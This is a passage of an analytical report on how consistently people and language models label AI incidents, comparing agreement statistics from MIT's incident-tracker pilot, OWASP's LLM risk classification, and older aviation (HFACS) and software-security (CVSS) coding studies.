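Microsoft's engineers chose among four causes and had a kappa of 0.89, while Jiao and colleagues' annotators chose among at least 11 failure modes and had an alpha of 0.67. Broader categories raise the percentage of matches, because merging two narrow labels removes any dispute between them. But they also raise the agreement expected by chance, so a coefficient can go down. The difference between the two studies is not enough to show that broad categories produce better agreement.

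The incidents involving children show how this would work. Merging the failure modes into their four families would raise chance agreement from about 18% to about 42%. The effect on alpha depends on how many of the estimated 41 disagreements were between failure modes in the same family:

| Disagreements within a family | Agreement after merging | Alpha after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.53 |
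| A quarter | 80% | 0.65 |
| Half | 86% | 0.77 |
| Three quarters | 93% | 0.88 |

Merging improves alpha only if more than about 29% of the disagreements fall within families. Both of the pairs that Jiao and colleagues single out fall within families, so an improvement is likely. If the share were as high as three quarters, the result would be almost the same as Microsoft's, and category width could account for the whole gap between the two studies. Jiao and colleagues could calculate the real value from the labels they already have.

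Broader categories make precedents harder to find. Under the merged scheme, a chatbot that discussed sex with 13-year-olds and a company that kept children's voice recordings would both count as failures of "human, organizational, and contextual deployment". Two annotators would agree on that label more often, but it would no longer help a developer find earlier cases like her own.

The number of categories cannot fully explain the differences in agreement. In the study of incidents involving children, the worst-case flag had only two possible answers but the lowest agreement of the three labels. The privacy annotators also gave yes-or-no answers, and their agreement averaged 0.94. Wei and Zhou used 21 categories and agreed on nearly everything. Many of their categories describe facts that a news report almost always states, such as whether the system drove a car or diagnosed patients. They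 had trouble separating two neighbouring categories, recruitment and supervision, and Jiao and colleagues' annotators also had trouble with neighbouring categories. A taxonomy with many categories may therefore cause few disagreements if most of the categories are clearly distinct.

### Access to the facts

Microsoft's engineers had evidence that annotators of public incidents rarely see, including runtime logs, monitoring dashboards and internal postmortems. This evidence should make it easier to agree on causes. For example, *Evaluation Blindness* classes a language model's wrong answer as an integration failure if the model retrieved an outdated document, and as model drift if the provider changed the model without telling anyone. A customer's account of the wrong answer would read the same in both cases, so an annotator would need the company's records to choose the right label.

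The worst-case flag's low kappa may also reflect gaps in the evidence more than any fault in the definition, because annotators had to use the flag when reports left it unclear whether the harm had fully happened. CSET's annotators had similar trouble telling actual intangible harm from possible harm.

High agreement is possible without internal records, however. Lee and colleagues relied on AIAAIC's public sources and still averaged 0.94, because such sources usually describe what a system did with people's data. Annotators seem to need inside information mainly to classify causes, and the only comparison on causes is between Microsoft's engineers and the annotators of incidents involving children. Besides having different evidence, those two groups labelled different kinds of incident, chose from different numbers of categories and followed different rules.

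The Microsoft figure may also overstate how well engineers agree about causes. The postmortems they read already contained a detailed account of the root cause, written by the people who handled the incident. Much of the labelling would then have been matching a stated cause to one of four categories, which two engineers could do consistently even if the postmortem was wrong.

The Microsoft rulebook told engineers that when an incident had several causes, they should choose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Engineers who follow this rule can agree perfectly on a category that depends on how the summary is worded. Suppose a faulty server node made requests time out. The rulebook lists bad nodes under infrastructure and timeouts under the inference engine. If the summary begins "requests timed out after a node failed", every engineer who follows the rule will choose the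 inference engine. If it begins "a node failed and requests timed out", they will all choose infrastructure.

Jiao and colleagues instead asked for the failure most directly implicated in the harm. Annotators had to judge how the harm came about, and two careful people can disagree about that. Some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.67 may therefore exist because the other rule let annotators agree without deciding which cause mattered most.

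## Blind tests with human raters and language models

In 2026 two groups had people and language models label the same incident records separately and compared the answers. In MIT's pilot, two reviewers agreed only weakly about how severe harms were, and several models matched the reviewers' joint labels better than the reviewers had matched each other. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern when raters decided whether a record fitted a described harm. Both tests are small, and MIT's compares two different kinds of agreement, so neither establishes that models label incidents as reliably as people do.

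### Two reviewers and ten incidents

According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has language-model labels for about 1,600 incidents. A pilot that MIT published in June 2026 was meant to check whether such labels resemble experts' labels. It covered 10 incidents, one from each of the seven domains in MIT's taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common domains in the database.

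Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on each incident. They followed the same instructions as the models and were told not to use outside knowledge. Each reviewer classified every incident under five taxonomies before the two discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

The five taxonomies were MIT's causal, domain and subdomain taxonomies, the tracker's severity scale, and the EU AI Act's risk levels (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable).

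Before discussion, the reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity ("fair" on Landis and Koch's scale) and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level ("moderate"). MIT suggests that the reviewers disagreed because their experience differed, some reports were incomplete, and applying the taxonomies required judgement.

The severity figure comes from 100 ratings because the reviewers rated each incident for ten kinds of harm based on CSET's categories. Most incidents cause only one or two of these, so many ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. Suppose both reviewers chose "negligible" for 84 ratings and the middle of the five levels for 4. On the other 12, one chose "negligible" and the other chose the middle level, with each reviewer giving the higher rating six times. They would match exactly on 88% of ratings, but their weighted kappa would be only 0.33. They would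 agree on 4 of the 16 ratings where at least one of them saw more than negligible harm.

The 100 ratings are also less informative than ratings of 100 separate incidents would be, because a reviewer who misreads one report may get several of its ten ratings wrong.

An older test found even less agreement about severity. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications imagine what harm their applications might do. The 42 participants came up with 989 harms from applications such as a maths tutor and an email summariser. Three raters from a pool of seven then judged each harm, rating on a four-point scale how far they agreed that it was likely and that it would severely affect the people concerned. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

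Wang and colleagues think the raters' different experiences and backgrounds may explain this. The task was also harder than MIT's, since the harms had not happened and there were no reports to consult. The raters had to decide for themselves what "severely" meant, whereas the tracker's severity levels have criteria that Mylius calls quantifiable.

Averaging the three ratings would have removed only part of the noise. If a kappa of 0.09 is treated as the correlation between two raters, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.23. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between the harms people identified with different tools, but ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference.

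Human raters working blind can also agree perfectly. In *Evaluation Blindness*, an outside engineer labelled 20 incidents and chose the same failure class as the author every time, even for four incidents the engineer considered ambiguous. One of the four was an error by a Waymo car that could have belonged to either of two classes. Both annotators based their choice on the cause named in the incident record, a gap in the company's test data. By contrast, MIT's reviewers would seldom have found a report that stated the severity level.

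### Eight models against the consensus

MIT compared eight models' labels with the reviewers' consensus labels. Four of the models were from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and the others were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. The table compares the models' performance with their original instructions to the agreement between the two reviewers.

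| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Measure | Models relative to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several matched or exceeded them; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 were furthest ahead |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Well below; Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2 scored below zero |
| Causal | 30 | Exact match | All eight were comfortably above |
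| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were close; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

Only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 matched or beat Sonnet 4 on nearly every taxonomy, so MIT considers them the best candidates to replace it.

The causal result is less impressive than it looks because a third of the causal ratings concern timing. Nearly every incident is "post-deployment", so exact matches on timing are likely by chance.

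The negative scores on the EU AI Act scale mean that the models matched the consensus less well than chance would predict, but with only 10 incidents, two disagreements can be enough to produce such a score. For example, if the consensus rates nine systems as high risk and one as limited risk, a model that rates a different one as limited and the rest as high matches the consensus on 8 of 10 incidents but has a weighted kappa of −0.11.

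The models still had difficulty with this scale. Across all the models and instructions MIT tried, 57% of the errors put the risk level too low and 43% put it too high. MIT thinks the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. They may also have confused the Act's levels with the severity of the incident. The Act assigns a level mainly according to what a system is for, so a hiring tool can be high risk even if an incident did little damage, and an ordinary chatbot may be limited risk even if its advice had terrible consequences. A model that rated severity instead would put the hiring tool too low and the chatbot too high.

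MIT therefore revised the instructions for this taxonomy. It asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined version did best overall, and it equalled or exceeded the agreement between the reviewers on all five taxonomies.

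### Did the models match the reviewers?

MIT concludes that the models' classifications have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". Like the AI Incident Tracker's similar claim, this conclusion is based on measuring the models' agreement with a consensus but the reviewers' agreement with each other.

The severity example above shows how much easier it can be to match a consensus. The two reviewers split on 12 ratings. Suppose their discussion settled half of each reviewer's splits in that reviewer's favour. Each reviewer would then differ from the consensus on only six ratings:

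| Comparison | Exact match | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer with second reviewer | 88% | 0.33 |
| Either reviewer with the consensus | 94% | 0.67 |

A model with a kappa of 0.50 against this consensus would exceed the human baseline of 0.33, although both reviewers agreed with the consensus more than the model did.

An expert who had no part in writing the consensus would probably score between 0.33 and 0.67. MIT did not test one, so nobody can tell whether the models that scored above 0.31 on its severity scale did as well as such an expert would have.

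De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a language model that identified, on a scale from 0 to 3, which of 171 work tasks AI had affected in each incident. On 100 incidents, the model's kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76. This was lower than the agreement between the researchers, even though a comparison with a consensus should favour the model.

Chance is another problem with MIT's result. For the three taxonomies with one rating per incident, a single incident changes the exact-match score by 0.10. A model that matches 8 of 10 incidents could have a true match rate from about 44% to 97%. Weighted kappa can change even more. Suppose the consensus rates three incidents as limited, six as high and one as unacceptable. A model that gets the first nine right and rates the unacceptable incident as high has a kappa of 0.83. If it rates that incident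 as limited instead, its kappa drops to 0.38. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and chooses its model based on patterns across the taxonomies.

MIT wrote the revised instructions to correct errors on the same 10 incidents it then used to score them. Trying several versions also makes a good score by luck more likely. A model that would match the consensus on 60% of incidents in the long run has a 17% chance of matching at least 8 out of 10. With six independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches 8 rises to 67%. MIT tested its six revised versions on the same incidents, so the attempts were not independent and the effect would have been smaller. The clarifications came from Opus 4.6, so they may suit the way that model interprets instructions better than they suit other models.

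MIT acknowledges that the instructions need testing on other incidents and plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for this. It also plans to reclassify the whole database with the updated model and instructions.

The AI Incident Tracker now rates 13 kinds of harm, but the pilot's reviewers rated only the original ten. The pilot has no agreement figures for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) or child sexual exploitation and abuse. CSET's annotators had more trouble agreeing on intangible harm than on tangible harm, so psychological and epistemic harm may be harder to rate than the average of the original ten.

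In April 2025, Mylius had estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity label one or two points away from a person's rating. He does not say how many incidents he checked. Larger errors were rarer, and some came from reports that were inconsistent or had little detail. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantified ones, such as financial loss.

At that time the tool rated severity from a structured list of harms it had extracted from the reports, because commentary in the reports had led the model to misclassify some incidents. MIT's reviewers read the reports themselves. If the tracker still worked this way in 2026, some differences between reviewers and models arose because they used different evidence.

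### Deciding whether a record fits a description

Mengesha and colleagues treated the model as one more rater and calculated its kappa with each person separately. This avoids MIT's problem because each kappa measures agreement between two individual raters.

The test came from work on counting incidents of a particular kind. A user writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject) and what happens to them (the risk event), and a language model searches a database for records that fit. The test used two questions, one about injuries or property damage involving autonomous vehicles and the other about chatbots and self-harm.

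For each record, a rater answered "true", "false" or "indeterminate" twice, once for the subject and once for the risk event. A record was a full match only if both answers were "true". Three people rated records for the vehicle question and four for the chatbot question, without seeing the model's answers. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is older and smaller than most of the models in MIT's pilot.

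| Mean kappa | Vehicles: between people | Vehicles: model with people | Chatbots: between people | Chatbots: model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more, on average, than people agreed with each other. It did less well on the separate answers. In the vehicle records, it was much worse than people at identifying the risk event, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80.

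The model's instructions may explain this, because Mengesha and colleagues told it to choose "indeterminate" over "false" when in doubt. If it chose "indeterminate" where people chose "false", the two answers counted as a disagreement about the risk event. But neither answer produces a full match, so the same records counted as agreement in the last row. The difference would not affect a user who only wants a list of matching records, but someone who reads the "indeterminate" records as possible matches would have many more to check.

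Mengesha and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check with negligible statistical power. Three people form only three pairs and four people only six, and the pairs overlap because each person belongs to more than one. The researchers ran one model once, so they could not measure whether it would repeat its answers or whether another model would agree with it.

One person's answers on chatbot full matches were identical to the model's (kappa 1.00). This agreement was unusually high compared with the other pairs, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to that rater. If the mean of 0.81 includes this pair, the other three pairs average about 0.75. That is still higher than the 0.68 between people, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few raters.

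The researchers sorted the database by the model's own answers into full matches, partial matches and non-matches, then sampled up to a fixed number of records from each group. The sample contains plenty of records that the model accepted, so it can reveal wrong acceptances. But nearly every record in the full database is a non-match, so the sample contains only a tiny share of those the model rejected and could easily miss relevant incidents among them.

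### How two small disagreements become a larger one

In the vehicle test, agreement between human raters had a kappa of 0.67 on the subject and 0.80 on the risk event, but only 0.56 on the full match. A disagreement about any one condition can change the overall result, as with CSET's four-part definition of AI harm.

The following invented set of 100 records gives almost the same three kappas. To simplify the test, raters can answer only "yes" or "no". Each rater answers "yes" to each condition for half the records, and each is the one who answers "yes" in half of the disagreements.

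| Answers of two raters | Records | Same verdict on full match? |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the subject and the risk event | 25 | Yes |
| They split on the subject, and both accept the risk event | 12 | No |
| They split on the risk event, and both accept the subject | 8 | No |
| They split on the subject, and both reject the risk event | 4 | Yes |
| They split on the risk event, and both reject the subject | 2 | Yes |
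| They agree on both conditions and reject at least one | 49 | Yes |

The raters disagreed on the subject for 16 records (kappa 0.68) and on the risk event for 10 (kappa 0.80). Six of these 26 disagreements did not affect the verdict, because both raters rejected the record on other grounds. The other 20 lowered kappa for the full match to 0.56.

Percentage agreement hardly shows the problem, since it falls only from 84% on the subject to 80% on the full match. The problem is clearer in the lists of matching records, where each rater would have 35 records but only 25 would be on both. A reviewer looking for precedents also has to apply several conditions at once, and each added condition gives two reviewers another chance to disagree.

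Agreement on the full match can be higher than agreement on one of its parts. For chatbots, people had a kappa of 0.51 on the subject but 0.68 on the full match. They may have disagreed about the subject mainly in records where they had ruled out the risk event, or disagreed about whether to choose "false" or "indeterminate". Neither kind of disagreement affects a full match. The two separate kappas are therefore not enough to predict agreement on the full match, which also depends on which records the raters disagree about.

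### Why models can agree and still be wrong

MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its ratings. Averaged over the five taxonomies, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent at 94% and Haiku 4.5 the least at 69%. Haiku 4.5 was nevertheless among the three models furthest above the reviewers on severity. That ranking might change on another run, since there were 10 incidents and Haiku 4.5 changed so many of its ratings.

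If the 94% rate applied to a single label on each of the tracker's 1,600 incidents, about 96 incidents would not get the same label every time. Some of them would appear in or drop out of a search for that label whenever MIT reran the model.

High self-consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but it does not make the labels correct. A model that misapplies the EU AI Act's definitions in the same way on every run will be perfectly consistent. Developers can also increase consistency without improving the model's judgement by lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Mengesha and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the minimum.

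Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, they are right more than 98% of the time, because they are rarely all wrong about the same incident.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a much less encouraging result. The study collected several language-model votes on whether each AI incident involved overreliance, meaning people had trusted an AI system too much. One of its authors then labelled 100 incidents that had unanimous votes, without seeing those votes. The author's label matched the unanimous one for 78 incidents, and kappa was 0.53.

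The reported rates imply that 37 incidents were voted to be overreliance and that the author agreed with 26 of those votes. The author also found overreliance in 11 of the incidents that had received a unanimous "no". However, these counts do not fit the study's description of its sample as 50 incidents with a unanimous "yes" and 50 with a unanimous "no", which would make the share of positive votes 50% instead of 37%.

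Some of the 22 disagreements may have been mistakes in the author's labels. Overreliance is also hard to define, because someone has to decide how much trust would have been reasonable. Even so, unanimous votes clearly fell short of the near-certainty that independent errors would have produced. According to the study, its labels are good enough to describe broad trends, but it recommends more human raters and a larger sample for stronger claims.

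Language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Like human annotators, they are given the same reports and instructions, so a misleading headline or an ambiguous definition can affect them all. They are also trained on much of the same text, and models from one company may share training methods. Four of the eight models in MIT's pilot came from Anthropic, so agreement among those four would be weaker confirmation than agreement among four models from different companies.

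When two people interpret a vague definition differently, their disagreement shows that it is vague. If every language model resolves the ambiguity in the same way, the labels look reliable and nobody has a reason to check the definition.

### A vote among three models

Lambros and Wilson (2026) used such a vote on a much larger scale in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes an expert ranking of the main security risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, wanted to compare the ranking with records of actual incidents.

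Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 each assigned the records to one of 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope. The records were then sorted by whether all three models agreed, two agreed, or each chose a different category. Of the 6,639 records with usable labels, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 came from AIAAIC, whose entries are closer to the news-based records in other AI incident collections.

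Lambros and Wilson checked the labels by hand and found that precision, the share of records under a label that belong there, varied widely. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. It was 13%, or about seven wrong records for every correct one, for weaknesses in vector and embedding systems, which applications use to retrieve relevant documents. The models often confused these weaknesses with poisoned data, a closely related category.

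They report precision for each category but not for each level of agreement among the models, so it is unclear how much more reliable a label is when all three models chose it. They also tested the models on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had labelled, and the models reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

The evidence is weakest for AIAAIC's records. All 323 hand checks for precision were on records from the vulnerability databases, so Lambros and Wilson had to assume a precision for AIAAIC's, starting from an average of 50% with a very wide range around it. For 16 of the 20 categories, they also had no direct measurement of how many relevant AIAAIC records the models had found, so they assumed a rate of about 1%.

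This matters for misinformation, which ranked second by incidents but only thirteenth among the experts. Its high rank by incidents depends heavily on AIAAIC's reports of deepfakes and false content. The 93% for prompt injection is almost no evidence of how far AIAAIC users can trust the misinformation label.

A deepfake of a politician can also fit three categories: misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and an attack that uses images or sound to get around safety filters. The human reviewers also found these cases hard to separate. If all three models chose misinformation, the record would count as strong agreement, even though the other two labels would have been reasonable.

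Lambros and Wilson give conflicting accounts of how the models handled records that fit no category. They first report that the models' consensus placed 2,394 records out of scope. Later they write that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used the out-of-scope label, even though about 38% of the records in their hand-labelled set were out of scope. The two passages may refer to different versions of the classifier. If the later passage describes the labels that users see, every irrelevant record has been filed under some risk and appears to be an example of that risk.

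Their reviewing procedure could help to measure shared errors. For 1,200 records, a person chose a label from the text alone, then saw the three models' votes and made a final decision. Seeing the votes may have influenced the final labels, but it could not have affected the first ones. Comparing the first labels with the votes would therefore show how often all three models agreed on a label that an independent reader would not have chosen.

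## What agreement older fields of incident coding have reached

AI incident databases were modeled on incident reporting in aviation and software security, and researchers in both fields have tested how consistently people apply the classification schemes used there. In aviation, safety professionals agreed fairly well when they sorted ready-made statements of cause into 19 categories, but naval aviators agreed poorly when they chose causes from a list of 147. In software security, experienced users split almost evenly on some questions, and many changed their ratings nine months later.

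### Human error in aviation accidents

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories in four tiers: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann based it on the psychologist James Reason's model, in which an operator's error combines with earlier weaknesses in the organisation. For example, a pilot might misjudge his height in fog after his superiors ignored complaints about his flying. An annotator could label the misjudgement "perceptual error" (an unsafe act), the fog "physical environment" (a precondition) and the ignored complaints "failed to correct a known problem" (unsafe supervision).

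In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) tested 125 safety professionals at the end of a two-day HFACS course. Each labelled the same 95 short statements from accident reports in several industries. One statement described a captain who chose to keep fishing despite a severe weather forecast. Agreement was 85% for the four tiers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79) and 69% for the 19 categories (alpha 0.67). Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded in the peer-reviewed version that HFACS is reliable, although by Krippendorff's standard both alphas support only tentative conclusions.

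Agreement varied widely between categories. Alpha was 0.82 for physical environment but only 0.46 for decision error, which annotators often confused with skill-based error. For one statement, 66% of annotators chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. For another, no more than 22% chose the same category.

The test was also easier than coding a real accident. The annotators did not have to find the causes in a report, and Ergai had reworded statements that people in a pilot test found ambiguous or usually got wrong.

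O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, set a harder task using the 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes, that the US Department of Defense had added to its version of HFACS. After two hours of practical training in the system, 123 naval aviators on a safety course chose the codes that applied to a written account of an accident. The account described a fixed-wing aircraft for 58 of them and a helicopter for the other 65.

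O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a coefficient called $r_{wg}$, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no choice it is approximately

$$r_{wg} \approx (2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who gave the same answer. An even split gives 0, a 70–30 split gives 0.16, and unanimity gives 1. O'Connor set 0.6 as the mark of substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of annotators to give the same answer.

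At least half the aviators chose each of seven codes for the fixed-wing accident and each of ten for the helicopter accident. None of these codes reached the 0.6 cut-off. The closest was inadequate command oversight, which 88% of the aviators chose for the helicopter accident. That is high agreement on one code out of 147, so the cut-off understates agreement in this case. But most of the other codes had much less support, and none for the fixed-wing accident exceeded 78%.

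The aviators agreed much more on what had not caused the accidents than on what had. Among the codes that most of them rejected, agreement exceeded 0.6 for 72% in the fixed-wing case and 88% in the helicopter case. Many of these rejections were easy, since anyone who sees that weather played no part can reject all the weather codes at once.

Codes that clearly don't apply can inflate an overall agreement figure, because annotators easily agree to reject them. Suppose two annotators each choose ten of the 147 codes and have five in common. They agree on 137 codes, or 93%, but 132 of those are codes that neither chose. They share only five of the 15 codes that at least one of them chose, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33.

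A later test shows the same pattern. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 military officers classify an aviation incident based on an interview with someone involved. Mean kappa was 0.75, but on average, at least half the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected. Ergai describes the coefficient as a "free" kappa, which treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely by chance. In the example with two annotators, free kappa would be 0.86, while Cohen's kappa would be 0.46.

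Agreement can also be low with the broader categories. According to Ergai's review of earlier work, Olsen and Shorrock (2010) had 11 Australian military air traffic controllers classify two incident reports under the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. The controllers agreed on 39.9% of category labels and 19.8% of the more detailed codes. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), four controllers and three human factors specialists used the original HFACS to classify causes that the researcher had already identified from 14 incidents. Category agreement was only 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists. Giving coders the causes in advance is therefore not enough to produce results like Ergai's.

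### A dispute over the same evidence

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers on the system, known as HFACS, and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability and that five of the other six had found HFACS unreliable. He argued that the review relied too heavily on overall coefficients, which were high in three of the studies because annotators had rejected codes that plainly did not apply.

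Shappell answered that nanocodes are additions by particular organisations and not part of HFACS. He thought it wiser to cut the 147 codes than to abandon the system. By then the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents. Burnham writes that it did so because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable.

The 19 categories may be reliable even though agreement on the 147 codes was poor, but a high coefficient based mostly on shared rejections does not show that people agree about causes. Two of the reviewers had developed HFACS, so they had a stake in the answer. Shappell was also one of Ergai's advisers, although the course instructors had no part in writing her survey.

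### Severity scores in software security

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a software weakness is. In version 3.1, a user answers eight questions, called metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the weakness over a network and how much confidential data it exposes. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical". FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the system and intends the score not to depend on who assigns it.

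Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each rated four weaknesses from short descriptions. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is calculated the same way as $r_{wg}$ for questions with two possible answers.

| Question | Weakness | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
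|---|---|---|---|
| Where can an attacker strike from? | Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Where can an attacker strike from? | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Must a user take part? | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Must a user take part? | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Does the damage reach other components ("scope")? | Five weaknesses | About 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

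In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's browser through a trusted website. In the reflected form, the victim has to click on a prepared link. In the stored form, the code is already on the page and runs for anyone who visits. The CVSS documentation counts the visit itself as taking part, so "yes" is the correct answer to whether a user must take part in either form of the attack. For the stored form, 42% of CVSS users did not choose it.

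The scope answers were even less informative, since they barely distinguished the weaknesses that affect other components from those that don't. About 60% of users answered "no" for each of the five weaknesses. Wunder and colleagues' answer key, based on official examples, gives "no" for three but "yes" for the two forms of cross-site scripting, so the majority was wrong about both.

Wunder and colleagues chose three metrics that experienced users had identified as troublesome and tested them on weaknesses where disputes were common, so these results do not apply to CVSS as a whole. But the weaknesses were well known, and included the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous.

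### When the same person labels twice

Wunder and colleagues repeated the survey nine months later with 59 of the original users. Each rated two weaknesses from the first survey, mixed with two new ones. Of these users, 68% put at least one of the repeated weaknesses in a different severity band.

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of these, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so the users had not become generally stricter or more lenient. A careless minority does not seem to explain the result either, since about 68% of users changed at least one rating, as would be expected if every user had been equally likely to change a rating.

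Users probably change their minds about ordinary weaknesses less often than the 43% suggests. Wunder and colleagues chose two of the four repeated items because people had disagreed about them in the first survey. The other two were minor security shortcomings that cause no damage by themselves, and some users thought CVSS should not apply to them. One user admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to bring the score down to "low".

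HFACS annotators were more consistent over a shorter period. Ergai had 59 of the 125 safety professionals label all 95 statements again after two weeks. On average, they chose the same category 78% of the time (alpha 0.77) and the same one of the four tiers 90% of the time (alpha 0.87). Individuals differed greatly, with one repeating 99% of the category labels and another 57%.

Two of Ergai's annotators would disagree on about 31% of category labels, and a retest suggests that one annotator labelling twice would differ from herself on about 22%. Roughly two thirds of the disagreement between annotators could therefore come from individual annotators being inconsistent, and the rest from lasting differences in how they understand the categories. The share from inconsistency may be larger, since some annotators probably remembered their first answers when they took the retest.

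Olsen and Shorrock found much less consistency when annotators worked from full incident reports. Four people reclassified five reports after 4 to 20 months and matched their own earlier category labels only 36% to 46% of the time. In Olsen and Shorrock's other test, different people agreed at about the same rate (39.9%), though both tests were very small.

AI incident studies seldom retest human annotators in this way. CSET's researchers attribute some of their annotators' disagreement to cultural and personal experience. If they are right, a retest should show annotators matching their own earlier labels far more often than they match a colleague's.

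### Training, definitions and broader categories

Cohen and colleagues found higher reliability in studies with more training. O'Connor similarly compares his aviators, who had two hours of practice with the system, with annotators in several studies with better results, who had 10 to 16 hours of instruction. Olsen's participants taught themselves from a workbook. But these studies also differed in their codes, cases and annotators. None randomly assigned people to more or less training, so they do not show how much an extra day of training would improve agreement.

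In the CVSS survey, Wunder and colleagues compared users' answers with the answer key and found no effect from years of CVSS use or from attending a FIRST course. However, only 11 users had taken the version 3.1 course and 13 the version 3.0 course, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit from the courses.

Users who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better by about 0.4 standard deviations. Careful people may be more likely both to look things up and to answer correctly, so the documentation may explain only part of the difference. About 30% of the users had never read it. The rule on stored cross-site scripting was already in the official examples, which suggests that a clearer definition helps little if annotators never see it.

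Ergai reports that kappa between pairs of annotators using HFACS rose from 0.65–0.70 in the first military studies to 0.93–0.95 in later ones, and thinks better definitions were probably the reason. The annotators may also have become used to each other's judgements. The definitions worked less well when researchers moved on to civilian accidents. Kappa was 0.65 and 0.75 in two commercial datasets and averaged 0.72 in a set of 2,500 general aviation accidents.

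Broader categories have a more consistent effect on percentage agreement:

| Test | Detailed codes | Categories | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Shorrock, 11 controllers | 19.8% | 39.9% | Not given |
| Olsen, four controllers | Not tested | 36.1% | 64.8% |
| Olsen, three specialists | Not tested | 34.5% | 56.4% |
| Ergai, 125 safety professionals | Not tested | 68.7% | 84.8% |

Some of this gain comes from chance. Ergai used five statements for each category, so chance agreement was about 5% for the 19 categories and 27% for the four tiers. Alpha, which corrects for chance, still rose from 0.67 to 0.79 because about half of the disagreements were between categories in the same tier.

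Tiers lose a good deal of detail, since a storm and a pilot's illness are both "preconditions for unsafe acts". O'Connor proposed the smaller step of cutting the 147 codes by at least a third and removing overlaps. For example, the definition of "complacency" includes an attitude of overconfidence, although "overconfidence" is a separate code. He did not test a shorter list.

### Differences in evidence

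HFACS annotators usually start from causes that accident investigators have already established. A US naval investigation board includes at least a safety officer, a flight surgeon, experts on the aircraft's maintenance and operation, and a senior officer in charge. Its members can examine technical records and question witnesses. AI incident annotators usually have only news reports, so Ergai's alpha of 0.67, measured on short statements of known causes, is a poor guide to the agreement they could expect.

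However, better evidence might not be enough to produce agreement. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 safety students into 30 mock investigation boards and gave each board evidence about an accident, which was closer to a real investigation than having one person read a summary. According to Burnham, overall agreement was acceptable but agreement on the causes was not, as in O'Connor's other studies.

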